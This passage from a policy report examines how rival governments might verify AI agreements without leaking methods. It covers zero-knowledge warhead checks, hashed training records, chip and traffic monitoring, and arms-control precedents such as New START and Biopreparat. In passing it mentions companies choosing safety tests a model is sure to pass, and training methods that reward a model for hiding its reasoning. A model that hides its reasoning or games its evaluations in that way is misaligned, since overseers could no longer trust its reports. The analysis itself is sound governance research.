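A halt that stopped research would leave fewer new methods available. MIRI's draft also lets the coalition limit chip production so that no country can build up a large stock before withdrawing. But existing chips would remain, and Scher and colleagues admit that a country that openly broke the agreement might be able to use them quickly.

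The gap between 50% and 20% is therefore a weaker argument for openness than it first appears. It suggests that governments shouldn't give up good regulation just to reduce leaks to covert projects, but a collapse is the larger risk, and published research could make it worse.

### What companies would lose

Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, would like total research transparency, but she says it would require forcing the world's most powerful companies to give up almost all of their intellectual property, and the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project expects the companies and many American officials to oppose total transparency.

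The paper containing the leakage table acknowledges that companies might have a legal claim to compensation. One variant would make them publish detailed patents, which competitors could read but not use without permission for some years. That might work between companies in countries that enforce each other's patents, but it wouldn't stop a covert project from using the patented research, since the project would already be breaking a more important agreement.

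Companies might also do less safety research if competitors could use the results for free. The author suggests large public subsidies, or temporary patents on safety techniques, which would allow the patent holder to deploy more capable models for a while. These patents would reward safety research with permission to take more risk, so regulators would need to be confident that the technique worked.

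Openness could discourage some tests even if money were available. Suppose a company wants to find out how often its model lies to users. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see a bad result. Under total research transparency, the public would see it too, so the company might choose a test that the model is sure to pass. The AI Futures Project lists this among the disadvantages of its own proposal and calls it an incentive for "safety theater". Outsiders could buy compute on the same campus and run the tests that companies avoid, but they would need funding and would lack the developers' everyday experience of where a model tends to go wrong.

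Cotra expects governments to settle for a more limited regime in which third-party auditors, but not the public, see the research. METR is trying out methods for such a regime, and she thinks these methods could achieve a great deal, especially if evaluators work inside the companies. But she thinks anything less than total research transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust the most powerful AI systems.

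## Can a state prove compliance without revealing its methods?

Third-party auditors would still leave knowing any methods they had to read. For some rules, they may not need to read any. Researchers are designing checks, known as privacy-preserving verification, that would show an inspector that a state has followed a rule while revealing very little else.

### Checking a warhead without looking inside

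Arms-control researchers faced this problem first, with nuclear warheads. An inspector has to confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead without learning its shape or materials, which are secret. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, past treaties limited missiles and bombers instead of warheads because there was no reliable way to verify that a country had dismantled its warheads.

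One solution, used in nuclear arms control research, is an information barrier. A device measures the radiation from a warhead, compares the result with an agreed standard and shows only a green or a red light. The standard can be an attribute, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or a template, which is a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. Such a device is hard to build because the host has to be sure that it won't leak its measurements, and the inspector has to be sure that a green light is genuine.

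In 2012 Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything more. They illustrate it with marbles. Suppose Alice has two bags of 40 marbles and wants to prove to Bob that the bags hold equal numbers, without revealing the number:

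1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. Every pair matches.
3. Alice empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, which already hold 612 marbles each.
4. Bob counts 652 marbles in both.

Bob can now be fairly sure that the bags were equal, because Alice would have had at most a one-in-ten chance of passing if they had been unequal. Three rounds would reduce that to one in a thousand. Bob still doesn't know how much the bags held, because 652 could be 612 plus 40 or 560 plus 92.

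The warhead check uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam passes through the warhead into a bank of detectors, each of which counts the neutrons that reach it. Suppose a detector would count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way and 500 behind a genuine warhead. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, and preloads every other detector with the number it needs, so that a genuine warhead always brings the total to about 1,200. The inspector then sees roughly the same total on every detector, which reveals nothing about the design. If someone has removed material and 650 neutrons get through, the total is 1,350 and the inspector can see the difference. The inspector also chooses at the last minute which set of preloaded detectors to use with each object. In the full version of the proposal, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the detectors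 never record the secret, so nobody has to hide it afterwards.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. When the inspected object matched the reference, the detector counts varied randomly around the expected total. The test clearly detected three of four altered arrangements. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a weaker signal that chance alone would produce about 1% of the time.

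Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the method in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They found that it shows that objects are alike, but the objects could all be empty containers. The inspector therefore needs one warhead known to be real, and someone has to guard it between inspections. A failed test also reveals part of the secret. The reviewers liked the inspector's last-minute choice best and thought it could be useful with other kinds of measurement. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* reported that researchers still hadn't fully worked out a protocol.

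### Committing to a record of a training run

RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (MIRI, 2024) are long surveys of how governments might verify compliance with AI agreements. Both include a method in which a developer commits to a record of its training run and inspectors later choose which parts to check.

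The commitment relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash. The check might go like this:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. At the end of each one it saves the model's weights, along with the code and data it used, and gives the inspectors a hash of everything. It keeps the files themselves.
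2. After the run, the inspectors choose some segments at random.
3. The developer loads the files for those segments into a small computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the training for each chosen segment and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.
5. The inspectors learn only whether each segment passed.

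If a share *p* of the segments is false and the inspectors check *k* of them, their chance of finding at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of the segments are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If a run of one million H100-days, the cap in the earlier example, is divided into 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 30,000 H100-days, or 3% of the original compute. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could do this in a month.

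A pass is good evidence that the declared code and data produced the declared model with the declared amount of compute. The inspectors learn how large the run was without learning how it worked. They also need to check what else the chips were doing, a task Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. If a site can supply two million H100-days in a year and the inspectors confirm how it used 1.96 million, the remaining 40,000 are far too few for a banned run.

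The main difficulty is the trusted cluster. In RAND's design, the inspecting country supplies, guards and runs the chips so that it can trust the results. The developer's country controls the room around them, watches the operators and limits what leaves it. Scher and Thiergart call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order". Repeating a training run also reproduces the weights only approximately, so researchers still have to work out how close a match must be and what further tests would show that a record is genuine.

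Simpler versions already exist for commercial use. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to inspect. The system hashes the work in blocks and lets the customer verify a random sample, without slowing the training much. But the customer and the cloud company have a contract and can go to court, and fine-tuning is a much smaller job than training a frontier model.

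A purely mathematical proof wouldn't need the trusted cluster, but it would take a lot of computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a less computationally demanding method, puts the time for each zero-knowledge proof that a model produced a given output at 803 seconds. A company that answers millions of requests a day couldn't generate such a proof for every answer.

### Reports from the chips

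AI chips could also provide evidence of how they were used. A feature called secure boot prevents a chip from starting without approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate identifying the code and data used to produce a model. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing each other their data. For example, the Chinese side could supply a test and the American side a model, and the chip would release only the score.

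Reports from chips could be more precise than any outside device's measurements, because a chip can record exactly what it computes. They could also reveal very little about a state's methods. The UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic.

That pilot was between partners. Rival governments would need the same features to withstand each other's best specialists, and neither trusts the other's chip suppliers. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and a competitor's versions of these features. Companies often can't fix flaws in a chip after making it, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's version on the H100 the most relevant so far, but says governments couldn't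 rely on such reports without further research.

### Watching traffic and power

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can help design them and can install them around existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. It hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends the inspectors only the hashes. The inspectors can later request the data behind a random sample of hashes. The developer delivers that data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors. By the formula above, if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 requests would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

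In this design, a passive glass component splits the light in the cable, so the developer receives a copy of whatever goes to the inspectors. The developer can then confirm that it contains only hashes, without needing a processor that both sides trust.

This check can't stop a secret training run, but it would make it very hard to get the results out of the building unnoticed. Guards have to make sure that all traffic passes through the device, and the developer has to store the data for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their design doesn't cover judging whether the declared work obeys the rules.

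Devices that read the traffic between individual chips could show much more about a computation, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment next to the chips. Scher and Thiergart think that one design, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, could be ready to install on existing chips in under two years.

One relatively simple proposal is to give a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer customers' questions, because sending text takes little data, but it couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The setup would probably require only minor changes to existing technology.

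Power meters reveal even less. Inspectors compare a site's electricity use with what its declared work should need, and look into any large difference. The method is imprecise, and researchers can't yet accurately predict the power use of every kind of job. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 5% error corresponds to 5,000 of them, which could reach the one-million-H100-day cap in 200 days. Meters are therefore better at ruling out a very large violation than a modest one. More sensors would reduce the error, but a sensor for every chip would require millions of devices.

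### Asking the people who work there

Large AI projects need many people, and any of them might report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With only 30 people, it would be 26%. But employees don't decide independently, and a government could choose loyal ones. RAND's survey therefore calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes and interviews unclear, while Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective. Both could become less useful as AI systems take over more of the work.

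Inspectors would have to protect employees who came forward. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees read parts of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

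Inspectors could interview employees using a fixed list of questions, such as whether the company has trained a model that it didn't declare. An official from the employee's own country could sit in and stop any other questions. Honest answers would show whether the company kept the rule, though an employee could still reveal a method by accident.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes require no new equipment, so governments could begin them almost immediately. They would also make the technical checks more reliable, since interfering with chips or meters usually takes several people, any of whom could report it.

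### What these checks can't settle

The nuclear methods work because both sides can say beforehand what they are looking for. Checking a compute cap is like checking an attribute, because inspectors only have to compare a number with a limit. Confirming that a company is running the same model that passed a test is like matching a template. Judging whether a new training method is safe fits neither approach, because the two sides can't say beforehand what inspectors should look for.

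| Rule | What inspectors have to establish | What they have to see |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on training compute | How many chips worked on the run, and for how long | Chip counts, hashes and power readings |
| A required safety test | That the right model took the test and passed | The result, if both sides trust the computer that ran it |
| A ban on a particular technique | That the code doesn't contain it | A yes or no, if a program can recognise the technique |
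| Approval of a new training method | That the method is safe | Probably the method itself |

Even if the American company with the new training method accepts and passes every check described so far, the Chinese auditors still won't know whether the method rewards the model for hiding its reasoning. The hashes would show that the company hasn't altered its records, and the repeated segments would show that the method produced the model. The traffic and power readings would show no sign of a second run.

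Inspectors could write a program to look for a specific fault and run it in the trusted cluster. But they can only do this for faults they have already thought of, and they inspect a new method partly to find faults they haven't. METR faced the same problem with its questionnaire when it couldn't ask the companies open-ended questions.

Limiting auditors to short answers would not necessarily keep a state's methods secret. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain only about 125 bytes of information, much less than a 100-word description of a training method, but 20 well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. If the auditors could choose each question after hearing the last answer, they could learn a good deal about an architecture. If both sides had to approve every question beforehand, the auditors would learn less about it but might also miss the danger.

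*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes writing good technical rules as a separate, unsolved problem, and warns that a compute limit or a benchmark score may not capture what governments want to prevent. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might require developers to get a safety case approved before building or deploying a dangerous system. They study compute thresholds instead because the science of AI safety is still too immature for anyone to say how inspectors would check a safety case.

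A ban on certain kinds of research is also harder to verify than a compute cap. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half required fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. No known method could find every computer of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need big clusters to find out which are useful. Inspectors could require developers to submit all the code for runs on those clusters, and an AI system could search it for unfamiliar methods. The system might report that a program contains a new training algorithm without revealing what the algorithm does.

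That would be enough to enforce a ban on new algorithms. If the two governments wanted to allow the safe ones, someone would have to examine each method more closely. An AI reviewer that both governments trusted could in principle do this in a sealed cluster and report only its verdict. Scher and Thiergart think such reviewers could verify complicated claims without leaking secrets, but only if AI technology develops favourably. The governments would also be relying on one AI system to judge whether another was safe. If they could already agree that the reviewer was competent and honest, they would have solved much of the problem the agreement was meant to address.

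### Do governments have to wait for new hardware?

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026), Choussat and Khoja argue that governments could begin without any of this technology. They propose "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the laboratories and data centers, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing, but they could not change anything.

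Most companies already collect this information for their own use, so they would only have to let the inspectors read it. AI agents could search the records and pass anything suspicious to a person. Choussat and Khoja think this would let governments enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own, or limits on which skills a developer may improve through post-training.

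Choussat and Khoja argue that foreign inspectors would learn little that their government couldn't get anyway, because trade secrets already leak through staff, publications and spying. They are responding to people who believe that neither government would accept inspections that expose these secrets, and that the tools for hiding them aren't yet secure enough to use against a determined state. On that view, a slowdown may have to wait for years of research.

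The evidence for that reply is mixed. Chinese models are closer behind than the gap in compute would suggest, but IFP attributes this to distillation, which doesn't reveal methods. Theft is also slow and incomplete, while an inspector allowed to read the code could learn about a new method the day someone wrote it.

In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, which used invented numbers, the inspected country lost up to 40 if inspectors could read its code, and a deal was possible only if it lost 25 or less from complete exposure. The extra loss from admitting inspectors might fall below 25 if spies would have taken most of those secrets anyway, but not if good security would have kept them safe. A country that expects to improve its security therefore has more reason to refuse inspections.

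Choussat and Khoja may also be too confident about how much inspectors would notice. The inspectors would rely heavily on the companies' own monitoring and on AI agents to search the records. OpenAI's monitoring had a serious flaw, and the AI agents used to investigate the Hugging Face attack were often wrong. Permanent inspectors would have more time than those investigators did, but they would also have to watch several companies.

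The two surveys fall between the two positions. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they describe need years of development, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, while the chip and network methods can't yet be relied on. It also says that inspections have historically had to avoid serious leaks to be politically acceptable. Other technical work doesn't address this question. *How to Catch a GPU*, for instance, doesn't assess legal, commercial or sovereignty objections.

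The disagreement is therefore mostly about what governments would accept. For a compute cap, governments may not have to choose between full access and a long wait, because inspectors could start by counting chips, examining cables and interviewing staff without reading code. Choussat and Khoja themselves expect governments to use the time gained from inspections to develop better technology.

Waiting for better chips and network devices makes less sense if governments want to approve new training methods one by one. The hardware could prove that a company used the method it declared, but people would still have to study the method to decide whether it was safe. Both governments would therefore have to admit inspectors who can read code, or agree to a simpler rule.

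## What happened when earlier rivals shared secrets or admitted inspectors?

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union stationed outside each other's missile factories inspectors who spent years on routine counting. In 1991 American and British scientists visited Soviet germ laboratories and met organised deception. How far these cases apply to AI depends largely on what the inspectors were looking for, because inspectors can't count algorithms as they can warheads.

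### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon won't arm until someone enters the right code, so a thief or a rogue officer can't set it off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons based with NATO allies in Europe. That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, talked about the locks in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear of them. Washington had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

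The United States mostly shared the idea of the locks. It withheld the circuits and the way each lock fitted into its warhead, since those details might have shown a rival how to bypass the lock and how the warhead worked. The Soviet Union put locks on its own weapons, but it is unclear how much the American hints contributed. Chinese weapons scientists reportedly asked for similar help in the 1990s and didn't get it.

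*Keep Your Enemies Safer*, Jeffrey Ding's study of such cases, argues that a state could share a simple safety technology by passing on basic information, but that sharing a complex one required close cooperation and trust. A rival's engineers could reinvent a coded switch once they knew that it existed. They would need much more help with a lock that is part of the weapon's electronics, and the people helping them would have to discuss the weapon.

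American laboratories cooperated more closely with Russia after the Cold War. From the mid-1990s, their scientists installed alarms, scales and record-keeping systems at Russian sites to prevent the theft of plutonium and enriched uranium. The work continued for about 20 years, until Russia ended most of it after annexing Crimea.

A similar programme with China lasted only a few years. Hecker used to run Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories involved. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the United States led in nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear security, while China had come late to all three and was eager to learn. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges between the laboratories stopped.

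The two countries later tried again, opening a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

The basic idea of a monitoring system for AI agents could spread the way the first news of PALs did. Helping a rival install a working system would be more like the work in Russia, with engineers on site for years. That help would also be more exposed to politics, because an unrelated spying scandal could end it, as happened with China in 1999.

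The comparison is weaker for techniques that make AI more dependable. Alignment training makes an AI system better at almost any job, whereas a PAL doesn't make a bomb more powerful, although a government with good locks may feel safer dispersing its weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the PAL case to argue that Washington may again want to make a competitor safer for America's own sake, but warns that doing so could also advance Chinese AI. It suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reports than to cooperate on technical work. It also argues that later cooperation is easier when experts already know each other, which is a reason to begin with modest topics.

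The gap between the two countries is also smaller in AI. The United States was so far ahead in nuclear security that it had little to learn from China and could decide what to teach. Chinese AI models trail American ones by about seven months, so a technique that would be safe to share with a country far behind might be enough to let China catch up.

### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each other's inspectors watching.

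They also had to make sure nobody built new ones. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled a banned missile, the SS-20, and still made a permitted one, the SS-25, with a similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived at Votkinsk and checked anything leaving the factory that could hold an SS-20, using X-ray equipment where necessary. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors only had to tell one missile from another, and neither team could move freely around the factory or read its blueprints.

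The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, but the treaty's ban on missiles continued. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, neither side could send inspectors under the treaty to check. The United States withdrew in 2019.

NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* explains that New START, the last of the START treaties on long-range weapons, adapted its checks from the START I treaty of 1991. New START combined satellites, data exchanges and notifications with up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Twice a year, the United States and Russia sent each other lists of their long-range missiles and bombers and the number of warheads they carried. The public saw much less, and after the first exchange Kristensen warned in *New START Data Exchange* that the rest of the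 world might learn less about the two arsenals than before.

Ten of the 18 inspections could include a count of the warheads on a missile. Inspectors chose the missile at short notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random inspections a year would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles within a year and a more than 99% chance within five years.

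This is the best precedent for a compute cap. Inspectors could count chips in covered racks in much the same way, and very few suppliers make the chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that the sensitive goods on one international nuclear control list each have between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield therefore borrows from nuclear agreements, but says the comparison would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

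New START was in force for 15 years, from February 2011 to February 2026, and its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads meant much the same at the end as at the beginning. But if a compute cap lasted equally long, a developer at the cap would finish with about 440 times as much effective compute as in the first year, even if regulation held algorithmic progress to 1.5x a year. The cap would then no longer limit what the two governments had agreed to limit, even if inspectors counted correctly.

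Even when items are easy to count, rivals can also disagree about which ones to include. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats Moscow's complaint that the United States met the treaty's limits by leaving out 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers. Washington said it had converted them so that they no longer counted, but Russia didn't accept this. A similar dispute could arise if an AI agreement exempted chips used only to answer customers' questions. Each side would want proof that the other couldn't quickly connect those chips for a training run.

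### Sharing data from missile tests

Telemetry is the closest thing in these treaties to an algorithmic secret. During a test flight, a missile broadcasts measurements such as its acceleration and how its engines are working. A rival who can read the signal can learn a lot about the design. For instance, if the thrust stays the same and the acceleration doubles, the missile has lost half its mass. Such calculations let analysts estimate how heavy a missile is and how much it can carry.

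START I needed this information because it restricted new types of missile, so each side had to be able to tell a new missile from a modified old one. Arms Control Association describes telemetry under that treaty as openly shared, with limited exceptions. New START dropped the restrictions on new types, and the parties then shared far less:

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on new types of missile | Yes | No |
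| Purpose of sharing telemetry | Checking those limits | Openness in general |
| Tests covered | Nearly all | Up to five a year, the same number for each side |
| Encryption | Banned, with limited exceptions | Allowed on every test that a party doesn't offer for exchange |

The New START annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense lets a party use any method to hide the signals from missile tests whose data it isn't sharing. In practice, the United States and Russia shared little of this data. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2013 that they had agreed to exchange data on one launch each from the previous year.

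The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, complained that Russia would probably share data on its ageing missiles and encrypt tests of the new ones. Whatever Russia actually did, this was a reasonable criticism of the rule, because a state that can choose which test to show has no reason to choose the most revealing one. Sharing data on the same number of tests also isn't an equal exchange when only one side is developing many new missiles.

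An AI agreement could repeat both parts of this history. Governments that have to judge new training methods would need something like START I's near-complete access, while governments that only count chips would not. A voluntary exchange of a few training records a year would reveal little, because each developer would offer its most ordinary runs. Even START I's version was easier to accept than sharing training code, because a rival who learns from telemetry what a missile can do still has to design and build one, while a rival who has the code can run it.

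### How New START ended

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty expired.

New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear arms, expired on 5 February 2026. Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) quotes Donald Trump calling the treaty "badly negotiated" and saying Russia was grossly violating it. He wanted a new agreement that included China, which has about 600 warheads and refuses to join until the two larger powers make deep cuts. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026)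 reported that Washington hadn't accepted Moscow's offer to keep the limits. Its source said the two governments weren't discussing the offer and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

The inspectors lost their access because of a pandemic and a war, not because the counting methods failed. Those methods had worked through more than 300 inspections. The information the inspectors had already gathered did only limited damage, because a list of missiles goes out of date. Knowledge of training methods would do more harm after an AI agreement broke down.

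### A secret programme inside a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention and then violated it on a huge scale. In 1973 the Soviets set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian medical enterprise while developing weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. By most accounts, it eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

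Western governments had grounds for suspicion from 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence agencies had collected a lot of worrying evidence, but they persuaded their leaders to confront Moscow only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in late 1989. Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who investigated the anthrax deaths, quotes the formal American finding of February 1991 that the Soviet Union was still violating the convention.

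Mikhail Gorbachev had by then agreed to visits, and each side eventually toured the other's sites:

| Date | Visitors | Where they went | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Americans and British | Four Biopreparat institutes | The hosts closed rooms, citing quarantine, and gave false explanations for equipment |
| December 1991 | Soviets | Three American government sites and a vaccine contractor | The visitors found the remains of a programme that ended in 1969 and said it could restart |
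| October 1993 and January 1994 | Americans and British | Four Russian sites, one for the second time | The visitors saw signs of large-scale work since 1975 but couldn't enter neighbouring buildings |
| February and March 1994 | Russians | Two Pfizer sites and a government laboratory in the United States, and a British drug company | The visitors found no current weapons work, and Pfizer was furious |

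The first visits to Soviet sites show how a host can obstruct inspectors it has agreed to admit. Months of negotiation over the details gave Biopreparat time to clean up and rehearse cover stories. At one institute, technical staff admitted they were studying smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At another, the hosts said that a machine suitable for milling dried germs into a fine powder was for grinding salt. The visitors recognised the lies largely because Pasechnik had told them what to expect.

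In September 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations, Russia signed a joint statement with the two Western governments. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia would allow unlimited access at any time to non-military biological sites. Working groups would discuss reciprocal visits to military sites, provided everyone respected confidential information. The visits to military sites never took place, and Russia never gave a full account of its violations. The process ended in 1996, when an American secretary of state did not answer a Russian letter.

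Even the non-military visits became narrower as the number of rules grew. Two of the Russian plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, but the visitors could enter only the buildings of the legal entity they had named. Russia offered to let them see the buildings next door if they gave up a visit somewhere else. An AI inspector could face the same obstacle at a data center that several companies share.

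### Why Washington rejected inspections in 2001

Moscow had insisted on return visits, and in the United States private companies had to host them. Pfizer worried so much about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. The visits probably did the company no commercial harm, but the American drug industry remembered them. In Britain, a team of government advisers helped Evans Medical prepare, and the company handled its Russian visitors comfortably.

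From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in July 2001. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). American officials argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats but would expose business secrets and defensive research. The drug industry's reaction to the 1994 visits contributed to the rejection, and critics suspected that the White House also wanted to protect secret biodefence work.

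According to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), most governments knew that Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well. The negotiations have never resumed. In a joint statement on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Russia and China blame the United States for walking out when the parties had almost agreed. That passage does not mention that Moscow had broken the convention for years.

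Frontier AI has more in common with this case than with missiles. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a cluster of chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. An inspector has to find out what the equipment is for, which means asking about the work. Private companies own most of the American sites, and the records inspectors asked for would contain those companies' secrets. A visit that revealed almost nothing upset the drug industry for years, so AI companies would probably fight much harder against inspectors who could read their code.

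Inspections are sometimes possible even when companies have business secrets to protect. Inspectors have visited private chemical plants under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. The industry helped to work out the rules, and the inspectors look mainly for listed chemicals, so companies know what they will want to see. AI companies might accept inspections on similar terms if governments could specify what to look for. Governments can do this for the number of chips, but not yet for the safety of a new training method.

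The Soviet programme is also a warning about how long a secret can last, since 16 years passed between Biopreparat's founding and Pasechnik's defection. If the yearly chance of exposure were 20%, as in an earlier example, a programme would have about a 3% chance of staying hidden that long. At 10%, it would have about a 19% chance. One case can't settle the true rate, but tens of thousands of employees clearly didn't act like independent potential whistleblowers. A hidden AI project might still need more than 16 years to catch up if it got no new methods from abroad. With total research transparency, catching up would take seven years by the earlier calculation, which assumed the present pace of algorithmic progress.

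A large AI project would be harder to hide than Biopreparat was, because it needs large buildings and a lot of electricity. Biopreparat could work in ordinary-looking institutes, where a few vials of germs were enough to start a new stock, and nobody had the right to inspect Soviet laboratories before 1991. The Soviet case is therefore most worrying for AI projects that need few chips, such as one that has found a very efficient training method.

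### Inspectors as cover for spies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Iraq, which hadn't volunteered for inspections, hid weapons and documents and complained that the inspectors were spying for the United States.

The complaint was partly true. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that Washington had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi security units. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported the official defence that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors, but only as a byproduct of their search for weapons. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the eavesdropping, which targeted the people who were hiding weapons from the inspectors.

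Two months later, a Washington Post article (Gellman, 1999) described a second operation that UNSCOM's leaders didn't know about. UNSCOM had cameras at weapons sites across Iraq, and until 1996 its inspectors had to drive out and collect the tapes. It then began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. According to Gellman's anonymous sources, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside the stations and placed some of the stations where the antennas could pick up the Iraqi army's microwave links. Most of what they heard was ordinary military traffic unrelated to banned weapons.

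Officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control. They went ahead because the stakes in Iraq were high and they thought discovery was unlikely. But some of UNSCOM's own staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when American spy planes flew over, and an Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed what was going on.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Rolf Ekeus, who ran UNSCOM when the relays were installed, didn't believe the story, because Iraqi technicians had often taken the stations apart and should have found anything unusual. His successor, Richard Butler, reportedly said that if the story was true, both men had been "played for suckers". American spokesmen declined to confirm or deny it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who insisted that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM.

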